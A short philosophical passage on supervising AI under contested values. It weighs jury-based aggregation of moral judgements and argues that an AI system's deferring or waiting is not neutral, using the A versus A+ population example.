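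In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate obstacles to supervising AI. Diverse juries are a reasonable response to biased judgement, but using them to address contested values requires deciding whose values count and by how much. A jury could represent a country, the world's population or the people a decision affects. The last option is particularly awkward here because the jury would decide whether the existence of the ten extra people in A+ would make things worse, and those people can't serve on it.

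Weighting the votes doesn't avoid the choice. Organisers have no record of jurors' accuracy on moral premises beyond a few settled cases, and weighting by confidence could favour jurors who have never considered an objection.

The organisers could instead give the same debate to several differently composed juries, act only on verdicts that all of them reach, and report the split when they disagree. Juries might well agree that a doctor should tell a patient about a serious diagnosis but disagree about the first premise. The juries could still all make the same error, but the organisers would at least know that the verdict did not depend on which of these juries they had picked.

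Irving and Askell propose a similar response to disagreement. An AI system that recognises a disagreement can choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or leave the matter for people to discuss further. If a mistake could be catastrophic, the system can wait and gather more information. They accept that doing nothing may not be the best choice, but hope that it is usually safe.

But waiting is not always neutral between the moral views in dispute. Suppose a government asks whether to fund a fertility programme that would lead to more people with good lives, and the juries split on the first premise. If the government waits, those people will not be born, just as if it had decided that A is better than A+.
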